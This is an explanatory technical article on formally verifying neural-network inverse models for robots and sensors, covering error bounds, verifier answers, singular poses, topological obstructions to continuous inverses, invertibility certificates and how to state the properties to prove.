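# Verifying neural networks that model inverse dynamics and other inverse mappings

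## Inverse models and what it means to verify one

An inverse model is a function that maps physical effects back to their causes. Physics usually supplies the forward model, written f, which maps causes to effects. For example, the laws of motion give the acceleration that a known torque produces at a robot's joint, and geometry gives the distance that each range sensor should read when a robot is at a known spot in a room. Control and measurement mostly need the reverse, such as the torque that will produce a wanted acceleration or the position that explains a set of readings. *LOInK* (Somerfield, Abood and colleagues, 2026) states the task as finding an x such that f(x) = y, given a forward model f and a known or desired output y.

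Researchers have trained neural networks to do this since at least 1992. The networks are often accurate, but nothing in their construction guarantees it. In *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks*, Sidrane, Katz and colleagues (2022) say this lack of a guarantee is why the networks are hard to use in safety-critical systems. Verifying such a network means proving an upper bound on its error.

### Three uses, and an arm with one joint

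Inverse dynamics is the mapping from a wanted motion (position, velocity and acceleration) to the forces or torques that produce it. For a robot arm the textbook equation adds up a handful of torques: one that accelerates the links, one for the forces that arise because the joints are already moving, one for gravity, and one for friction. Trinh, Geist and colleagues (2025), in *Newtonian and Lagrangian Neural Networks*, write it with matrices for an arm with any number of joints. With a single joint it shrinks to one line. Picture a 1 kg mass at the end of a weightless rod 1 m long that hangs from a motor, and measure the angle from straight down:

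torque = 1·acceleration + 0.1·velocity + 9.81·sin(angle)

Torque is in newton-metres (N·m), the angle in radians, velocity in rad/s and acceleration in rad/s². The 1 is the arm's inertia, 1 kg·m². The 0.1 is friction that grows with speed, and 9.81 N·m is the torque needed to hold the rod out horizontally. The equation as it stands is the inverse model. Solved for acceleration, it becomes the forward model:

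acceleration = torque − 0.1·velocity − 9.81·sin(angle)

Suppose the rod is 30 degrees from the vertical and moving at 1 rad/s, and the controller wants an acceleration of 2 rad/s². The motor must supply 2 + 0.1 + 4.905 = 7.005 N·m. If a neural network returns 7.205 N·m instead, the arm accelerates at 2.2 rad/s². Because the inertia is 1, a torque error causes a numerically equal acceleration error. The arm is a useful example, even though nobody needs a network for it, because anyone can calculate the correct torque at any point and see what a proof about a network does and does not cover.

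Inverse kinematics maps a desired position of the robot's hand to joint angles that reach it. It involves only geometry, not forces, but it can still be difficult because an arm with more joints than the task requires can usually reach the same point in infinitely many ways.

The remaining use is measurement. In an example from Sidrane and colleagues, a network must infer a robot's two coordinates in a room from noisy readings of its distance to two beacons, placed in the corners of one wall. Their larger example is an aircraft fuel gauge, which infers the mass of fuel from pressure and acceleration sensors.

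### Why engineers use neural networks

Often no formula for the inverse exists. According to Somerfield and colleagues, closed-form solutions for inverse kinematics cover only standard arm designs, and numerical optimization can't be used when the forward model is unavailable or too slow to run in real time. Inverse dynamics has a formula, but real motors depart from it. Trinh and colleagues attribute this to wrong values for masses and lengths, poor models of friction, motor behaviour and elasticity, and measurement errors. On a 1,250 kg industrial robot with six joints, they compared several learned models with the textbook equation, using the manufacturer's parameters and a fitted friction term. With the data scaled to between −1 and 1, the equation's root-mean-square error ranged from 0.40 to 0.74 depending on the joint. A plain neural network had errors of 0.06 to 0.19 on five of the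 joints and 0.44 on the other.

A network can also learn behavior that no equation specifies. *MimicIK* (2026) describes a network that learns joint commands from recorded robot motions, including how human demonstrators used the arm's redundant degrees of freedom. Training penalizes commands that disagree with the forward kinematics. This penalty reduces errors on the training data but does not bound them anywhere.

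A network can also be faster, though how much faster depends heavily on the method it replaces. For the fuel gauge, Sidrane and colleagues measured 26 seconds per query for a Bayesian sampling method, which sometimes failed to settle on an accurate answer, and 6 millionths of a second for the network. On a four-legged climbing robot, the learned method of Somerfield and colleagues was on average 31 times faster than constrained optimization. The case for a network's speed is weaker for an ordinary six-joint arm. *Explainable Neural Inverse Kinematics for Obstacle-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2025) reports about 2 milliseconds per iteration for a classical solver and under a millisecond per answer for networks.

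Most of the verification methods apply to one simple kind of network, the feedforward ReLU network. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned vector, and then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, to each number. The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Two ReLUs are enough to compute the absolute value, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). Like the absolute value, the whole network is piecewise linear. Its inputs divide into regions, and within each region the network is a linear function plus a constant. A ReLU network can therefore only approximate the sine in the arm's equation with straight segments, and the practical question is how large the error gets and where.

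### Formal, empirical and probabilistic guarantees

A formal guarantee is a statement about every input in a specified set, and it holds relative to a specified model of the plant (the physical system that the engineer controls or measures). *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) gives the general form as follows: if the input x belongs to a set X, then the network's output belongs to a set Y. For the one-joint arm, a guarantee might be that the network's torque differs from the equation's torque by at most 0.5 N·m for every angle between −90 and 90 degrees, every velocity between −2 and 2 rad/s and every acceleration between −5 and 5 rad/s².

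The theorem covers all of the infinitely many inputs within the ranges and none outside them. It also depends on the equation. If an extra 0.2 kg hangs from the end of the rod, holding the rod horizontal takes another 1.96 N·m that the equation leaves out. The theorem is still true, but the network's torque may now be wrong by more than four times the error the theorem allows.

Papers on learned inverse models usually report a score on a test set. The engineer holds back part of the data, runs the network on it and summarises the errors. *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems* (2026) reports that its model explains 88.8% of the variation in an industrial robot's torques, against 88.1% for a plain network and 62.0% for a linear model. Clasmeier, Habekost and colleagues (2026), in *MorphIK*, report a precision of about 5 cm on robot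 arms that their network had never seen in training. These are averages or typical values over the tested points. They don't bound the error at untested points, and an average can hide a region where the model does badly. In the comparison by Trinh and colleagues, every learned model did well on joints 1 to 3 but had an error of about 0.43 or 0.44 on joint 5. A single figure for the whole robot would have obscured that difference.

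One advantage of test scores over proofs is that they can reflect physical effects missing from the robot's equations, whereas a proof covers only those equations. Trinh and colleagues took their test data from the robot itself, so their scores reflect its unmodelled friction.

A probabilistic bound lies between the two and limits how often the error exceeds some value. Such bounds are hard to avoid when sensors are noisy. The noise in the beacon example follows a normal distribution, which has no largest value, so a worst case over all possible noise would be useless. Sidrane and colleagues cut each beacon's noise off at three standard deviations, a range that holds 99.73% of the probability for one beacon and 0.9973² = 99.46% for both together. They then proved that the two coordinates are wrong by at most 3.95 and 3.96 feet (about 1.2 m) for every position in the robot's region and all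 noise within the cut-off. If the noise model is right, these limits are guaranteed to hold with a probability of at least 99.46%.

A bound that comes from random sampling is weaker in that it holds only at some confidence level, because the sample may be unrepresentative. In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues note that many probabilistic methods no longer count as formal methods, but allow that they can be reasonable when part of the problem, such as input noise, is random.

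### What a verifier returns

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and tries to determine whether the property holds. It returns one of three answers. "Verified" means it has a proof. "Falsified" comes with a counterexample, an input in the set for which the output violates the property. "Unknown" means the program could not decide, often because it ran out of time.

The scoring at the field's annual competition gives a fair idea of how users value these answers. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an unknown or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150, as many points as fifteen correct answers earn. When two tools disagree, the organizers look at the counterexample, since anyone can run the network on it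 and see whether the property fails. A proof is much harder to check independently.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as verified, and complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds. Most fast methods give up completeness for speed. They compute a set that contains every output the network can produce, and perhaps some that it cannot. If the whole set satisfies the property, so does the network. If it does not, the violation may come only from outputs the network cannot produce, so the result is inconclusive. *FAME* (2026) describes this as a "don't know" state.

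Suppose a network for the one-joint arm has a largest torque error of 0.3 N·m, and the engineer wants to prove that the error stays below 0.5. A sound verifier that computes an upper bound of 0.45 returns "verified". One with looser bounds might compute 0.8 and have to return "unknown", although the property is true. If the engineer tries to prove that the error stays below 0.2, no sound verifier can return "verified", and a complete one will eventually find an input where the error exceeds 0.2.

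Exact solvers can be complete for a ReLU network alone. Inverse models are harder to verify because the property also involves the forward model, which contains sines and square roots. Sidrane and colleagues enclose those functions between straight-line bounds so that their solver can handle them. The resulting error limit is sound, but it may be somewhat larger than the true maximum error.

A program can also search only for counterexamples, which is called falsification. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) classes it among the methods with weaker guarantees because it is good at finding bugs, but a search that finds none doesn't prove that there are none.

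### Why testing alone falls short

The European aviation regulator's rules for vertical take-off aircraft allow at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours (a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁹) in the most demanding category, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. Sidrane and colleagues cite Koopman and Wagner's *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016) for the point that showing by testing that a system fails at most once in a billion hours takes at least a billion hours of testing, which is more than 100,000 years.

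If failures arrive at a constant rate r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). A system that fails on average once every 10 million hours, a hundred times more often than the target allows, has about a 90% chance of completing a million-hour test without a failure. Such a result therefore barely distinguishes it from a system that meets the target. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one failure per billion hours, the tester needs about three billion hours without a failure.

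In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before failing. Observing one failure would take 1,141,550 years when testing one unit, or 114 years when testing 10,000, and one failure is too few to estimate the failure probability reliably.

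A network can run in simulation much faster than an aircraft can fly, which makes testing by random sampling more practical. An earlier analysis by Zakrzewski, which Sidrane and colleagues discuss, put the necessary number of samples at around 10¹⁰ and judged that feasible for a fast enough system. At 6 millionths of a second each, that many network queries take about 17 hours. But the resulting failure rate applies only to the distribution the tester sampled from, and if that distribution is even slightly wrong, the assurance is lost. Random samples also tend to miss the worst points when there are many variables. Sampling came close to the proved maximum error in the two-beacon room, but on the fuel gauge, with twelve sources of noise, the largest error it found was well below those found by an optimizer.

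A proof avoids both problems within its stated set of inputs, because it does not depend on how often each input occurs. A proof alone does not certify an aircraft to one failure in a billion hours, because sensors and processors can still fail and the plant model may be wrong. Each of these needs its own evidence.

### The order of work

Two steps come before the proof. The engineer first checks that an inverse exists, because if two different fuel levels gave identical sensor readings, no network could tell them apart and no proof of accuracy could succeed. The next step is to specify the property to prove, that is, which error to bound, over which set and against which plant model. In the process Fink and colleagues describe for this step, a safety engineer states the requirement, a control engineer makes it concrete and a specialist in formal methods translates it into logic, usually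 over several rounds.

A proof about the network alone covers one input and one output at a time. When the network drives a motor, each output changes the next input, so the engineer must use the proven bound to analyze the closed loop, in which the plant and its controller act on each other over time. Once the system is operating, someone has to keep checking that the real arm or fuel tank still behaves like the model in the proof.

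## Check that an inverse exists

A feedforward network gives one answer for each input, and the answer changes continuously as the input changes. Some physical relations have no such inverse, because two causes produce the same effect or because the correct cause jumps while the effect changes smoothly. In either case, no small error bound holds, however long the network is trained, so no verifier can prove one. An engineer can often discover this from the forward model before training anything.

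When two causes share an effect, the harm depends on which error matters. The recovery error is the distance between the true cause x and the network's estimate g(f(x)), where g is the network. The round-trip error is the distance between the wanted effect y and the effect f(g(y)) that the network's answer produces. The network returns the same estimate for two causes that share an effect, so for at least one of them the recovery error is at least half the distance between them. This makes the network unsuitable for a fuel gauge, since only one fuel level is the true one. The network may still work for a robot arm, because any joint angles that put the hand on the target will do, and so the round-trip error can be zero.

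Uniqueness is less of a problem for inverse dynamics than for inverse kinematics. In the one-joint arm's equation, each combination of angle, velocity and acceleration determines exactly one torque. With static friction, however, many torques can produce the same motion. If the joint sticks until the torque differs from the gravity torque by 0.5 N·m, every torque in a range 1 N·m wide leaves the arm at rest, and no network can recover the torque from the motion with a worst-case error below 0.5 N·m.

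### One target, two poses

Take an arm that moves in a plane and has two links of length 1. Let a be the shoulder angle and b the elbow angle, measured from the direction of the first link. The hand is at

(cos a + cos(a + b), sin a + sin(a + b)).

To reach the target (1, 1), the first link can lie flat and the second point up, with joint angles (0°, 90°). Or the first can point up and the second lie flat, with joint angles (90°, −90°).

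If the training data contain both poses equally often and training minimizes squared error, the best single answer is their average, (45°, 0°). That is a straight arm with its hand at (1.41, 1.41), which misses the target by 0.59. If 70% of the examples show the first pose, the best answer moves to (27°, 36°) and the miss shrinks only to 0.49. More data or a larger network won't help, because the average minimizes the training loss.

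An arm with spare joints can reach the same point in infinitely many poses, and these can fall into several separate families, as DeMers and Kreutz-Delgado explain in *Global Regularization of Inverse Kinematics for Redundant Manipulators*. For a planar arm with three links of lengths 5, 4 and 3, the joint angles that reach a given point form either one closed loop or two, depending on how far the point is from the shoulder. The average of the joint angles on a loop generally doesn't lie on the loop.

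### Singular positions

The two poses of the two-link arm merge when the arm is straight. With links 1 m long and an elbow angle of b, the hand is 2·cos(b/2) metres from the shoulder. If the target moves in from full reach by a small distance of δ metres, the elbow must therefore bend by about 2√δ radians, which is 1.1° for the first 0.1 mm and 11.5° for the first centimetre. At full reach, the slope of elbow angle against hand distance is infinite.

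Engineers call such a position singular. The Jacobian, the matrix that converts joint velocities into hand velocities, loses rank there, and the hand momentarily cannot move in some direction. A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so its slope is bounded and it cannot exactly match an inverse whose slope becomes infinite. At full reach this causes little error, because the correct elbow angle is still continuous.

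The other singular position of this arm is more serious. When the elbow folds completely, the hand sits on the shoulder at every shoulder angle. If a target passes 1 mm from the shoulder at 0.1 m/s, the shoulder joint must turn at 100 rad/s, about 16 revolutions per second, to follow it. Pavešić (2017), in *A Topologist's View of Kinematic Maps and Manipulation Complexity*, describes a two-joint pointing device that follows a flying object. If the object passes close to the device's vertical axis, the device may have to rotate impossibly fast to track it.

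Some controllers invert the Jacobian to turn a desired hand velocity into joint velocities. The entries of that inverse grow without limit near a singular position, as 1/a does near a = 0. *Rethinking Neural-based Matrix Inversion* (2025) proves that networks built from many common components stay bounded around a singular matrix, so they cannot approximate the inverse there. A finite error bound for such a network must exclude a neighbourhood of every singular position.

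Gottlieb's *Topology and the robot arm* identifies the rotational singularities as the positions in which all the joint axes are parallel to one plane. Pavešić also gives Gottlieb's proof that an arm with only rotating joints has singular positions, however many joints it has, if it must point in every direction or take every orientation. Better arm design therefore does not remove the problem, though extra joints make it easier to steer around the singular positions.

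### When no continuous inverse covers the workspace

It may be impossible to choose one pose for each target so that the pose varies continuously over the whole workspace. For example, the two-link arm can reach every point of a disc of radius 2. For targets on the edge the arm is straight, so the shoulder angle equals the direction of the target and makes one full turn as the target goes once around. If a continuous inverse covered the disc, the number of turns would stay the same as the circle of targets shrank to the centre, because it is a whole number and cannot jump. But the number of turns is zero for a single point, so no continuous inverse covers the disc.

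By the same argument, any network that covers the whole disc misses some target on the edge by at least 2, the full length of the arm. If it missed every target on the edge by less than 2, the elbow would never fold completely and the hand would stay on the target's side of the shoulder. The shoulder would then still have to make its full turn, which is impossible.

Gottlieb proved a general version for arms with any number of rotating joints, and Pavešić sets out the proof. No continuous inverse exists over all pointing directions, all orientations of the hand, or all combinations of position and orientation. For orientations, the proof compares loops. One full turn of the hand about an axis is a loop of orientations that cannot shrink to a point, but two full turns in succession can. A continuous inverse would turn the single turn into a loop of joint angles that also cannot shrink to a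 point unless it is repeated. No such loop exists, because any loop of joint angles that can shrink to a point when followed twice can also do so when followed once.

A continuous network that covers all orientations also has an orientation error of the full 180° somewhere. If its error were always below 180°, one could continuously rotate each result to its target along the shortest path, which would lead to the same contradiction.

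Many numerical methods follow the target step by step from the current pose, but this does not avoid the theorem. Pavešić reports Baker and Wampler's result that such a method returns the joints to their starting angles after every closed path only if it is equivalent to an inverse function. Some arms do have a continuous inverse because their workspace has a different shape. One is the SCARA, a common assembly robot, whose workspace is shaped like a doughnut.

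A related obstruction comes from how rotations are represented. The angle of a rotation in a plane jumps from 360° to 0° although the rotation itself changes continuously. The pair (cosine, sine) avoids this jump. In three dimensions, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* that no representation with four or fewer numbers is continuous, which rules out the usual choices, Euler angles and quaternions. Five or six numbers are enough; the first two columns of the rotation matrix, for example, give six. When networks were trained to encode and reproduce rotations, the discontinuous representations gave mean errors up to 6 to 14 times higher, and some rotations were still wrong by more than 170° after training had converged. A continuous representation removes this discontinuity but not Gottlieb's obstruction, which concerns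 the joint angles themselves.

### Inverses that are unstable over time

A plant can have exactly one correct command at every moment and still have an unusable inverse. Suppose the output at each time step is twice the previous command minus the current one:

y(k) = 2u(k − 1) − u(k).

When the command steps from 0 to 1, the output first goes the wrong way, to −1, and then settles at 1. The exact inverse is u(k) = 2u(k − 1) − y(k). If the system starts at rest and the desired output is a constant 1, the inverse produces the commands −1, −3, −7, −15 and so on. Each command correctly gives an output of 1 until the motor reaches its limit.

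Control engineers call such plants non-minimum phase. Examples include aircraft, the tips of flexible arms and hard disk drives (Zhou, Helwa and Schoellig, 2017, *An Inversion-Based Learning Approach for Improving Impromptu Trajectory Tracking of Robots*). A small error bound at each step does not prevent the growth, because the exact inverse causes it.

Their remedy is to learn a stable approximation by leaving commands out of the network's inputs. The network receives only the current and upcoming values of the desired trajectory, so it has no memory through which commands could build up, and a bounded trajectory always gives bounded commands. The relation in the example above can be rewritten as u(k) = (y(k + 1) + u(k + 1))/2. If the command changes slowly, u(k + 1) is close to u(k), which gives the approximate inverse u(k) = y(k + 1). This is exact for a constant trajectory and slightly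 wrong for a slowly changing one. The method needs a plant that an ordinary controller has already stabilized and a trajectory known a few steps ahead. Zhou, Helwa and Schoellig used it on a pendulum on a cart and on a modified quadrotor, and found that giving the network more information could make the system unstable.

### A test for a learned forward model

When the forward model is itself a neural network, no formula shows where its inverse breaks down. Cui, Bertalan and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming*, turn the question into an optimization problem. Let f be a continuous function and B a compact set, meaning closed and bounded, such as a box. Define

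p* = the largest value of ‖x − y‖ for x and y in B with f(x) = f(y).

Then f is invertible on B exactly when p* = 0. If f is invertible, only pairs with x = y satisfy the constraint, so the largest distance is zero. Conversely, if the largest distance is zero, no two different inputs share an output. When p* is positive, the pair that attains it is a counterexample.

For the two-link arm, we measure the distance between two poses by the joint angle that differs most. When the shoulder ranges from 0° to 90° and the elbow from −90° to 90°, p* is 180°, which is the distance between the two poses that reach (1, 1). If the elbow ranges from 10° to 170° instead, p* is zero.

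For a ReLU network, a solver can compute p* with a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program contains two copies of the network, one with input x and the other with input y. Linear constraints keep both inputs in the box and make the two outputs equal. A binary variable for each ReLU in each copy records whether the ReLU is on or off, and further binary variables pick out the coordinate in which x and y differ most. With m inputs and n ReLUs, the program has 2(m + n) binary variables.

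One run determines whether f is invertible on one box. Cui and colleagues use bisection to find the largest invertible box around a chosen point. They start with a radius at which f is invertible and a larger one at which it is not, test the radius halfway between, and repeat on the half that still contains the boundary. Ten rounds narrow the gap about a thousandfold. A variant fixes y at the chosen point and finds the largest box in which no other input gives the same output as that point. This box is at least as large as the invertible one, because only the chosen point's output has to be unique.

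They first tried the method on a random network with one input, two hidden layers of ten ReLUs and one output. The network was invertible within radii of 0.157, 0.322 and 0.214 around the inputs −1.8, −1 and −0.3, respectively. No other input within 0.553 of −1 gave the same output as −1.

The next experiment used the Brusselator, a model of an oscillating chemical reaction with two concentrations. The forward model maps the current state to the state one time step later, and the inverse recovers the earlier state. Each state has a unique past under the exact differential equation, but under Euler's method, the usual step-by-step approximation, the earlier concentration solves a cubic equation and can have three values. Cui and colleagues trained a ReLU network on this map. Around a state on the reaction's repeating cycle, the program found a square that just touched the curve where the map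 folds over, and a larger square that reached the nearest false past state. A separate numerical root finder confirmed both. Shorter time steps gave larger invertible regions.

In this case the missing inverse is a fault of the model, and the certificate covers only the learned function.

Invertibility also doesn't guarantee that small output errors cause only small errors in the recovered input. If the elbow of the two-link arm ranges from 0° to 90°, p* is zero, but the inverse is infinitely steep at full reach. Cui and colleagues point to a stronger measure, the largest number L′ for which ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≥ L′‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs. The inverse then stretches distances by at most 1/L′. To account for sensor noise, an engineer can replace f(x) = f(y) with the requirement that the outputs differ by at most ε in each coordinate, which keeps the constraints linear. If noise can shift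 each reading by ε/2, two inputs that meet this requirement can produce the same readings, so any estimator's worst-case recovery error is at least half the new maximum distance. The engineer can calculate that limit before training an inverse model.

### How hard the test is

These programs are practical for small networks. Cui and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs on a two-variable oscillator. They certified that it is invertible where both coordinates are between -3.08 and 3.08, a slightly larger region than the one its training data came from. In timing tests with a 30-minute limit, the number of inputs affected the running time more than the number of neurons did.

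There are theoretical reasons to expect trouble with larger ones. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) studies a single ReLU layer over all possible inputs. A function is injective if it never maps two different inputs to the same output. A ReLU layer is injective exactly when the weights of its active ReLUs form a matrix of full rank in every linear region. For example, ReLU(x) alone is not injective, because it maps every negative number to zero, but a layer that outputs both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) is.

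They proved that deciding whether a layer is injective is coNP-complete. If a layer is not injective, there is always a short proof of that, but no algorithm can decide every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their algorithm takes time proportional to (d + 1)^d times a polynomial in the size of the layer, where d is the number of inputs. For six inputs, (d + 1)^d is 117,649. The earlier method, which goes through the linear regions, instead has a factor of up to about m^d for m neurons, which is 10¹² for six inputs and 100 neurons.

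The improvement does not extend to networks with two or more hidden layers. The September 2026 version of *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm for these networks can have a running time that is exponential only in the number of inputs and otherwise grows as a fixed power of the network's size. These are worst-case results over unbounded inputs, so a particular network on a small box may still be easy to check.

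### Ways around a missing inverse

The simplest remedy is to restrict the domain. Keeping the elbow of the two-link arm between 10° and 170° removes both singular positions and only about 1.5% of the area the hand can reach. With links 1 m long, the elbow then never turns more than about 0.66° for each millimetre the target moves. The remaining area is a ring, so the shoulder angle still has to jump somewhere if the network outputs it as a plain number. To avoid the jump, the network can output the angle's cosine and sine instead, or the engineer can exclude a slice of the ring.

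Measurement problems sometimes come with a suitable restriction. In the room with two beacons, each pair of distances fits two positions, one on either side of the line through the beacons. The beacons stand in the corners of one wall, so the false position is outside the room.

Another remedy is to fix one solution branch, for example by training only on poses with a positive elbow angle. This works when singular positions separate the branches. They don't in cuspidal robots, which can move from one solution to another without passing through a singular position. According to *A review of cuspidal serial and parallel manipulators* (2022), a numerical demonstration in 1988 disproved roboticists' long-held belief that singular positions always separate the branches, and a 1992 paper pointed out the error in a published proof.

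Several robots now on sale are cuspidal, including the FANUC CRX-10iA/L, the Kinova Link 6 and the ABB GoFa (Elias and Wen, 2025, *Path Planning and Optimization for Cuspidal 6R Manipulators*). A cuspidal welding robot can follow a closed seam once without trouble, finish in a different solution from the one it started in, and get stuck at a singular position on the second pass. The configuration labels in the manufacturers' software do not reliably identify the branch. The CRX and the GoFa can have up to sixteen solutions for one hand pose, but the software for each returns at most eight. An engineer who wants a single branch for a cuspidal arm has to define it by a region of joint angles on which the forward model is invertible, rather than by a label such as "elbow up".

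The remaining option is to produce several candidates. DeMers and Kreutz-Delgado sort the training data by branch and propose learning a separate inverse for each, with an extra input that selects a pose when the arm has spare joints. The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of joints, though they thought the method might be feasible for seven-joint industrial arms. Elias and Wen use no learning and instead compute every solution at each point along a path, link the compatible ones in a graph and search for the shortest route. One straight-line move of the GoFa had eight solutions at the start and ten at the end, but only six feasible paths. A similar move of the CRX had two feasible paths.

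If each hand position must have a single pose, some jumps may be unavoidable. *Global redundancy resolution via continuous pseudoinversion* (2018) chooses poses to keep the boundary where they jump as small as possible. An engineer can then exclude a strip around that boundary and verify the network on the rest. If the engineer uses several networks, each needs a proof on its own region. The rule that switches between them needs separate analysis, because a switch can require a large joint movement even when both networks' answers are accurate.

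## State the property to be proved

Before a verifier can check a requirement such as "the network must be accurate", the engineer has to restate it as a condition on the network's inputs and outputs, with a number for the largest acceptable error. The table lists seven such conditions for an inverse model g with forward model f. Each must hold for every input in the verified domain, the set of inputs that the proof covers.

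| Property | Condition | Example of use | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery error | ‖g(f(x)) − x‖ ≤ u | Fuel gauge, position from beacons | Behaviour on readings that f cannot produce, such as those of a broken sensor |
| Round-trip error | ‖f(g(y)) − y‖ ≤ r | Inverse kinematics | Which of several possible causes the network picks |
| Output limits | a ≤ g(y) ≤ b | Maximum torque, joint stops | Accuracy |
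| Sensitivity to noise | ‖g(y) − g(y′)‖ ≤ K‖y − y′‖ for y and y′ near a given point | Noisy sensors | Accuracy |
| Monotonicity | If one input rises and the rest stay fixed, the output does not fall | More pressure means more fuel | How much the output rises |
| Agreement with a reference h | ‖g(y) − h(y)‖ ≤ d | Replacing a formula or an older controller | Errors in h itself |
| Physical consistency | vᵀM(q)v > 0 for every v ≠ 0 | Learned inertia matrix M at joint angles q | Whether the values in M are right |

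Output limits, insensitivity to noise and monotonicity are useful alongside an error bound but cannot replace one. A network that always returns zero torque satisfies any output limit that includes zero, is unaffected by noise, and never lowers its output when an input rises. An error bound, however, can imply an output limit. For angles within ±90°, velocities within ±2 rad/s and accelerations within ±5 rad/s², the one-joint arm never needs more than 5 + 0.2 + 9.81 = 15.01 N·m, so a network that is always within 0.5 N·m of the correct torque never outputs more than 15.51 N·m.

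### How recovery and round-trip error relate

Suppose that any two causes x and x′ in some region satisfy

m‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

Roughly, the slope of f lies between m and L. Now let y = f(x) and let x′ be the network's answer g(y). The middle term becomes the round-trip error and ‖x − x′‖ is the recovery error, so

round-trip error ≤ L × recovery error,

recovery error ≤ round-trip error / m.

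For the two-link arm with its elbow between 10° and 170°, the hand's distance from the shoulder changes by 0.087 to 0.996 metres per radian of elbow angle. A distance error of 1 mm therefore means an elbow error of at most 0.66°, as before, but an elbow error of 0.66° guarantees only that the distance error is at most 11.4 mm. Converting a bound one way and then back loosens it by a factor of L/m, here 11.4, so it is better to prove a bound directly on the error that the requirement limits.

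When two causes share an effect, m is zero and the second inequality gives no bound. If the network reaches (1, 1) in one of the arm's two poses, a verifier checking a bound on recovery error would return the other pose as a counterexample, with an elbow error of 180°, even though the hand is exactly on target. The property to be proved here should therefore bound the round-trip error. The engineer may also want output limits, to keep the joints off their stops, and a sensitivity bound, so that a small movement of the target does not make the arm switch poses.

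For measurement, a small round-trip error can be misleading. In the room with two beacons, a network that placed the robot behind the wall, at the mirror image of its true position, would have a round-trip error of zero. Round-trip error can be converted to recovery error only if the network's estimate also lies in the region where m holds, so the engineer must first prove that the estimate stays inside the room.

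Sidrane and colleagues require the network to recover only the part of the state that matters, and let the rest vary freely within its limits. They computed bounds for the whole room and for each cell of a grid. The errors in the x-coordinate tended to be larger at small y, and those in the y-coordinate at large y. The bounds for each cell show where another beacon or more training data might help, which a single worst-case figure would not.

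### Units

A torque error of 0.5 N·m causes an acceleration error of 0.5 rad/s² on the one-joint arm, which has an inertia of 1 kg·m², but 2.5 rad/s² on an arm with an inertia of 0.2 kg·m². The slope of f is 1 divided by the inertia, so the same limit on acceleration error gives a different limit on torque error for each arm.

With several joints it also matters how the error divides between them. Put 1 kg at the elbow and 1 kg at the hand of the two-link arm. At elbow angle b its inertia matrix, which converts joint accelerations into torques, is

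M = [3 + 2·cos b, 1 + cos b; 1 + cos b, 1].

When the arm is straight, M is [5, 2; 2, 1], with eigenvalues of 5.83 and 0.17. A torque error of total size 0.5 N·m can cause an acceleration error between 0.09 and 2.9 rad/s². Bounding only the size of the torque error therefore leaves the size of the acceleration error uncertain by a factor of 34.

Scaling can also make an error bound misleading. If the training software maps torques between −20 and 20 N·m to the range −1 to 1, a proven error bound of 0.025 in the network's units is 0.5 N·m at the motor. When a network returns quantities with different units, such as a mass and an angle, each needs its own limit, because a combined norm would add kilograms to radians.

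### Sensitivity, monotonicity and inertia

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) defines sensitivity as the extent to which a network's output varies when its inputs change. It defines stability as the extent to which the output stays the same, which differs from the meaning in control engineering. The standard also distinguishes local properties, which concern the neighbourhood of one sample, from global properties, which cover all possible inputs. Local properties are easier to specify and more common. Fink and colleagues say that most tools handle only a small region around a fixed input, usually with linear conditions on the output. Global properties are easier to specify for inverse models than for image classifiers, because an angle or a pressure has a physical range that an engineer can write down.

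If the constant K is too small, the network cannot be accurate. For the two-link arm, near an elbow angle of 10°, the correct elbow angle changes by about 11.5 radians per metre of change in the hand's distance. Suppose someone proves K = 5 for a network that computes the elbow angle from this distance. Between 10° and 20° the distance changes by 2.28 cm, so the network's output can change by at most 6.5° when it should change by 10°. The output must therefore be wrong by at least 1.7° at one or both ends of that range.

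Monotonicity is worth proving when the direction of a relation is certain but its size is not. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from Collins Aerospace in which networks estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from 400 to 800 sensor values. Some properties require the estimate to respond monotonically when the inputs shift by 5% to 20% from a given point. Others perturb 2 to 16 inputs by 5% to 40%, or require the estimate to stay within a set range whenever the inputs are within set ranges.

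For the one-joint arm, monotonicity means that torque rises with acceleration, which must hold because the slope is the inertia and no object has negative inertia. With more joints, the corresponding condition is that M is positive definite, meaning that the kinetic energy ½vᵀMv is positive for any nonzero vector v of joint velocities. For two joints, this requires M₁₁ > 0 and M₁₁M₂₂ − M₁₂² > 0. In the example above, the second expression equals 2 − cos²b, which is at least 1. A simpler test avoids the products by requiring each diagonal entry to exceed the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. This arm fails that test when straight, because one row has a diagonal entry of 1 and an off-diagonal entry of 2, so the verifier has to handle multiplication.

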